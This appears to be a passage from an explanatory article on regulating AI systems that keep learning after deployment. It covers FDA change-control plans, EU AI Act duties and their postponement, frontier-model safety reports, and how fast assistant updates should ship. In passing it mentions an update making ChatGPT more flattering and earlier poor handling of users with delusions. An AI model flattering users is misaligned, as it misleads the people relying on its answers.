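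Suppose an app detects suspicious moles in photographs. The manufacturer's plan for updating it might allow retraining on pictures from new phone cameras, provided the app still detects at least 90% of cancers in a test set kept out of training. If the updated app detects only 88%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The manufacturer also couldn't use the plan to turn the app into a test for a different disease.

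The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. Under Article 43, a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. They must also address any feedback loops that remain. Suppose a hiring tool favours graduates of elite universities, and recruiters interview the people it recommends. If the company then trains the tool on records of who was hired, the tool's own bias will look like evidence that those graduates are better.

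These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, they apply from August 2, 2028.

### Which assistants the rules reach

Neither set of rules covers an assistant just because it learns from feedback. The FDA's plans apply to medical devices, and whether software counts as one depends mainly on what its manufacturer intends it to do. The EU's rules for high-risk systems also depend on intended use. Neither applies when ChatGPT plans a trip to Singapore, but a company that builds a hiring tool on the same model could have to meet the EU's requirements.

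That company would also have to monitor its tool for as long as it was in use, even though another firm controlled the underlying model. Facchini points out that the Act does not appear to set a notice period for changes to that model. The provider's changes could surprise the company even if it had a carefully documented plan for its own changes.

Other rules apply directly to the most capable general models, but they focus on severe risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with such rules in the EU. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports for its most capable models, and must revise them if post-training changes a model's capabilities. An update that made ChatGPT more flattering but not more capable might not require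 a revision.

### How fast should updates be?

Delaying a correction can also do harm, because people go on using the faulty version while the company reviews the change. ChatGPT‑5's responses to users with delusions improved greatly between August and October 2025, and a rule that froze the August version for a year would have kept the worse behaviour in place. Fast updates also let a company train on reactions to the current model, and each update is usually smaller, so rolling it back loses less.

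But releasing updates more often helps only if the company learns about its mistakes before it builds on them. The company can reasonably expect that when code doesn't run, though a tenant may need months to discover a missing notice period, however often updates are released.

A company could therefore set different speeds for different changes, as the FDA's plans do. It might let feedback adjust the length and layout of answers every day, within tested limits and with essential facts protected. Changes to how the assistant disagrees with users, handles a crisis or uses its authority to act would wait for slower tests and human review. But all these behaviours depend on the same weights, so the company would have to test the second group of behaviours even when it meant to change only the length of answers.
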